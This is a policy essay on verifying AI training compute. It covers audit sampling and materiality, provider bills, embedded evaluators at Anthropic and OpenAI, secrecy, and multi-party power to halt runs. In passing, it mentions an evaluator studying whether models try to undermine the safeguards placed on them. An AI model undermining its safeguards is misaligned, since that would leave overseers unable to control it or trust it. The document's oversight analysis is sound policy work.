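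Compute providers can record a customer's use without the customer's help. Heim and colleagues compare them to airlines, which keep records on passengers, check identities and can refuse boarding. But the providers' joint ledger would leave out the sites that a developer owns. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same rules to a company that supplies its own computing, so that it couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal.

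Providers also compete with their customers. A shared ledger could let Google see how much computing Anthropic rents from Amazon. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their proposal covers only customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But those few customers are the providers' main rivals in AI. A neutral office could collect the records and show each provider only its own.

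A national regulator can compel companies to hand over records. In the closest computing precedent, the US export-control agency requires data centres it has approved in advance to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but these reports cover the chips, not what they were used for. The agency also lacks money and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for its 2027 budget would be enough. They therefore prefer methods that private companies can carry out alongside the agency.

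An international body could compare developers in different countries, which no national regulator can do, but it would depend on those countries for its budget and access. It wouldn't need to hold the detailed ledger, because each country could keep its own and have inspectors check it, as in nuclear accounting.

The developer is the only practical keeper of the detailed record. The harder decisions are who checks it and who receives a copy.

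### What a compute auditor would sign

Financial audit is the closest working model for a record that one party keeps and another checks. A company's managers prepare the accounts, and an outside firm tests them and signs an opinion that they contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. The firm doesn't check every entry or guarantee that nobody committed fraud.

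The auditor usually looks first at internal controls, the company's own safeguards against errors. For a compute ledger, the auditor could submit a large job without a run identifier to see whether the scheduler refuses it, or ask an engineer to try to change an old entry. If the controls work well, the auditor can test fewer entries.

The auditor's chance of finding a disguised training run depends heavily on how they pick those entries. Suppose the developer ran 50,000 jobs over the period and one team disguised a training run of 5 million chip-hours as a single customer-service job. An auditor who picked 100 jobs at random would have a 0.2% chance of picking that one. Financial auditors often give larger amounts a greater chance of selection. If the auditor did the same here by giving each of the example company's 113.3 million chip-hours an equal chance, 100 draws would have a 99% chance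 of hitting the disguised job at least once.

Checking a sample of ledger entries won't reveal a job that nobody entered. Financial auditors face the same problem with unrecorded debts, so they also start from payments and suppliers' statements and check them against the books. A compute auditor could do the same with the bills, meter readings and chip counts described earlier. The bills should come straight from the provider, because a developer could alter its copies.

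Deciding how large an error must be to count as material needs more thought than in finance, where 5% of profit is a common rule of thumb. Five per cent of the example company's chip-hours would be enough for a run of 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is too much to ignore when the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 700,000 chip-hours, would be safer. An auditor would also have to be stricter near a threshold, because a 5% error could change the legal position of a model reported at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but not of one reported at 4 × 10²⁵.

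With these pieces, an auditor's opinion on the three-site company might read:

> We examined the compute ledger for 1 March to 30 April at sites A, B and C. In our opinion, it does not omit or mislabel more than 700,000 chip-hours. Under the European Commission's counting rule, run R-17 used between 1.3 and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider at site C confirmed its hours to us directly. We did not search for undisclosed sites.

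The opinion treats hours and operations separately because an auditor can count hours but only estimate operations. Its last sentence states a serious limitation, and a reader who wants assurance about secret sites would also need the searches for chips and buildings.

Nobody could sign such an opinion with much confidence yet. Developers have no common format for the records, and auditors have not agreed how large an error must be to count as material, or what counts as good evidence. The necessary skills also belong to different professions. An accountant knows how to test controls but may not notice that a utilisation figure is impossible. An engineer would notice, but may have no training in judging evidence from someone with a motive to mislead. Until standards exist, a team of both could carry out what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they report the tests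 and their results without giving an overall opinion.

Finance has never fully solved the problem of auditor independence, because companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year. American law now requires a committee of the board to hire the auditor, requires the lead partner to be replaced after five years, and bars the auditor from selling the client many other services. All three rules would be easy to apply to audits of training compute.

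Liability would transfer less well from financial auditing to compute accounting. Investors who lose money because of false accounts can sue the auditor, which gives it a reason to be careful. If an auditor wrongly confirms that a model is below a compute threshold, the public is at risk, but it has no contract with the auditor and may never learn of the error. A law would probably have to let a regulator fine the auditor or withdraw its licence.

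The nonprofit METR already writes something like an audit opinion when it reviews Anthropic's reports on its models' risks. For a 2025 pilot review, METR received three kinds of unpublished evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on such evidence, which is good practice, but all three kinds came from Anthropic. An audit of a compute ledger would also need evidence from outside the company, such as the provider's confirmation in the sample opinion.

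### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Later that month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments: the monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight mentioned earlier.

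Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This resembles an audit of internal controls, and a company could include its compute ledger among those controls. But none of the four commitments mentions computing. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies say they will meet to establish standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to agree on a format for compute records.

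Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators can have one of two lower levels of access. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

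These terms probably let METR see compute records, although they don't explicitly include them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company can't publish for commercial reasons, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. The reported list of things METR can't see also omits compute. Even if METR can see the records, the terms don't commit it to adding up Anthropic's chip-hours or asking Google and Amazon to confirm them.

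OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the safeguards placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI says that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the assessment, but it does not list job schedules, chip inventories or bills.

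METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to compute accounting, because it concerns the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR can sample the run's checkpoints and the model's attempts at its tasks. It might be able to use these samples to estimate the number of operations in that run, but it couldn't use them to find out whether OpenAI had other large runs.

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo Research may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others make similar criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise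 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Its terms on interviews, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let it publish what an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. A compute auditor would need the same right, because a refusal to confirm the number of chips at a site would itself be informative.

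Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the government examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The arrangement is weaker than that, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and no law requires them to keep any. For a compute ledger, this matters most when a developer has crossed a threshold without reporting it, because the developer could then let the agreement lapse.

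### Commercial secrets and spies

A ledger shows when a developer started its next large model and how big the model will be. A competitor could use this to time its own releases or buy up chips, and an investor could use it to trade shares in the developer's suppliers. Developers' caution about METR's work suggests that they take such risks seriously. In November, METR published a separate study of the pace of Anthropic's research, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that "we redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

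A compute total reveals much less than the details of a training method, but frequent totals can reveal the timing of large runs. If a developer reported 30 million chip-hours in January, 31 million in February and 82 million in March, anyone could guess that a large run began in March. Publishing only annual totals, several months late, would hide this. A regulator could still receive the early notice that the law requires and keep it confidential.

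The developer could also give yes-or-no answers instead of totals. A verifier might ask whether any model has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and learn nothing else. The rules would have to fix the questions in advance, because a series of them can reveal the total. If a verifier knows that a model's total lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, five well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range whose upper end is only 15% above its lower end. Yes-or-no answers also make mistakes harder to find, because a "no" based on a wrong utilisation figure looks the same as a correct one.

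For a short answer to be trustworthy, somebody has to calculate it from the full records without disclosing them. Baker and colleagues propose doing this kind of analysis on computers that both sides can inspect and physically secure. For a ledger, the developer would load its job records and the providers their bills. A program that both sides had read beforehand would compare them and release only the agreed answer. Both sides would then watch staff erase the machine. Building trusted machines that can repeat parts of a training run is a large unsolved task, but adding up a ledger is much easier. Fifty thousand job records would fit on an ordinary laptop, so the two sides would have to trust only one simple computer.

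Foreign spies are a greater concern than competitors because they don't have to respect confidentiality rules. A register of every developer's sites, chip counts and schedules would help a rival state judge how far ahead its competitors were, and might help it plan sabotage. The best protection is to leave out whatever the check doesn't need. For example, the ledger can contain hashes of saved models instead of the models themselves, so someone who stole the ledger couldn't use it to copy a model.

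### Customers and small firms

If providers report on AI developers, they might also report on their other customers. Heim and colleagues answer that providers can report without looking at a customer's code or files. This protects the content of customers' work well, but it does less to keep their usage private. A record that a drug company rented 5,000 chips in May could be valuable to its competitors.

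Heim and colleagues also cite laws that make telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' activities for a set time. These laws show that such record-keeping is workable, but a privacy campaigner would see them as a warning, because they cover people who are not under suspicion. Another risk is commercial, since foreign customers who distrust American oversight could move to providers elsewhere. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want several countries to adopt the same rules.

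A size limit addresses much of this. Baker and colleagues would cover only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, 2,000 chips running for three months use 4.3 million chip-hours and perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Very few customers use that much. However, a limit that required both many chips and a long period would miss fast runs, since 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. A limit set in chip-hours alone would be safer because it would catch this run, which uses 7 million chip-hours.

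The limit also spares small firms the cost of an audit. At $2 per chip-hour, run R-17 cost about $200 million, so a $500,000 audit would add 0.25%. The same audit would add 6% for a firm that used 4.3 million chip-hours, and it could ruin a start-up that used a hundredth of that. Firms just above the limit could instead submit their providers' bills and a single page of totals, and face a full audit only if the two did not match.

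### Power over everyone's training runs

Whoever could see and stop all large training runs would have great power over the industry. A government could halt the work of a company that had criticised it, or delay a foreign competitor until a national one caught up. Even without such an order, companies would be under pressure because they would know the government could give one.

Some people want a public authority to have part of this power. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared it to the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly. The analogy supports a power to stop a particular product after it fails a test, but not a general power to switch off computing, since an aviation regulator can't remotely shut down an engine in flight.

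Giving record-keeping and enforcement to separate bodies would remove much of the danger. The body that holds the ledger could report a problem, but another body would hear from the developer and decide what to do, and courts could review that decision. The separation is harder to maintain when one device does both jobs, such as a chip that counts its own operations and stops working without permission. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

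The number of approvals needed to stop a run determines who can force a stop and who can block one. If five parties each hold a key and any three can stop a run, one government can't do it alone, and two can't prevent a stop that the other three support. If all five had to agree, any one of them could protect its own companies by refusing. The choice of parties matters as much as the number of keys, because under the three-key rule, three parties that always vote together could stop any run they liked.

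Approval also takes time, and a run that had become dangerous might need to stop within hours. One compromise would let a single party order a three-day pause, which would end automatically unless enough others confirmed it. A wrongful pause of R-17 would waste at most 5.8 million chip-hours, or about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. The party that ordered it could be liable for the loss.

### One copy or several

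Within a single company, it makes sense to keep one central copy of the ledger. The developer has access to all the information in it, and most of the errors described earlier, such as a run that changes its name between sites, can be spotted only when someone sees every site's entries together.

The case for a central copy is much weaker when it would span companies and countries. Such a copy would make comparison quick and let the keeper search for patterns nobody had thought to ask about. But a single break-in would expose every developer's records, and one corrupt official could alter or misuse them.

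Alternatively, each party could keep its own ledger and compare it with the others' on request. To check R-17, a verifier would ask the developer for the run's chip-hours at each site and the provider for the hours it billed at site C. The two figures for site C would differ by the 2.4 million idle chip-hours, which the developer would have to explain. The verifier would learn nothing about the provider's other customers or the developer's other models.

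Separate ledgers have two weaknesses. The first is that someone has to know what to ask for, so a developer that rented from four providers under four names could escape notice if no request covered all four. The second is that a party expecting a difficult request could rewrite its records first. Depositing a hash of each ledger with an outsider every day would expose later changes, and a rule on how long to keep the records would forbid deleting them early.

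A small central record is needed alongside the separate ledgers to address the first weakness. Each quarter, providers could send the regulator one line for each customer above the size limit, listing the customer's verified owner and total chip-hours. The regulator could add up the chip-hours for each owner and request the detailed entries only where the total looked wrong. A thief who stole this record would learn roughly how much computing each developer had rented, but not what it had trained or when it had started.
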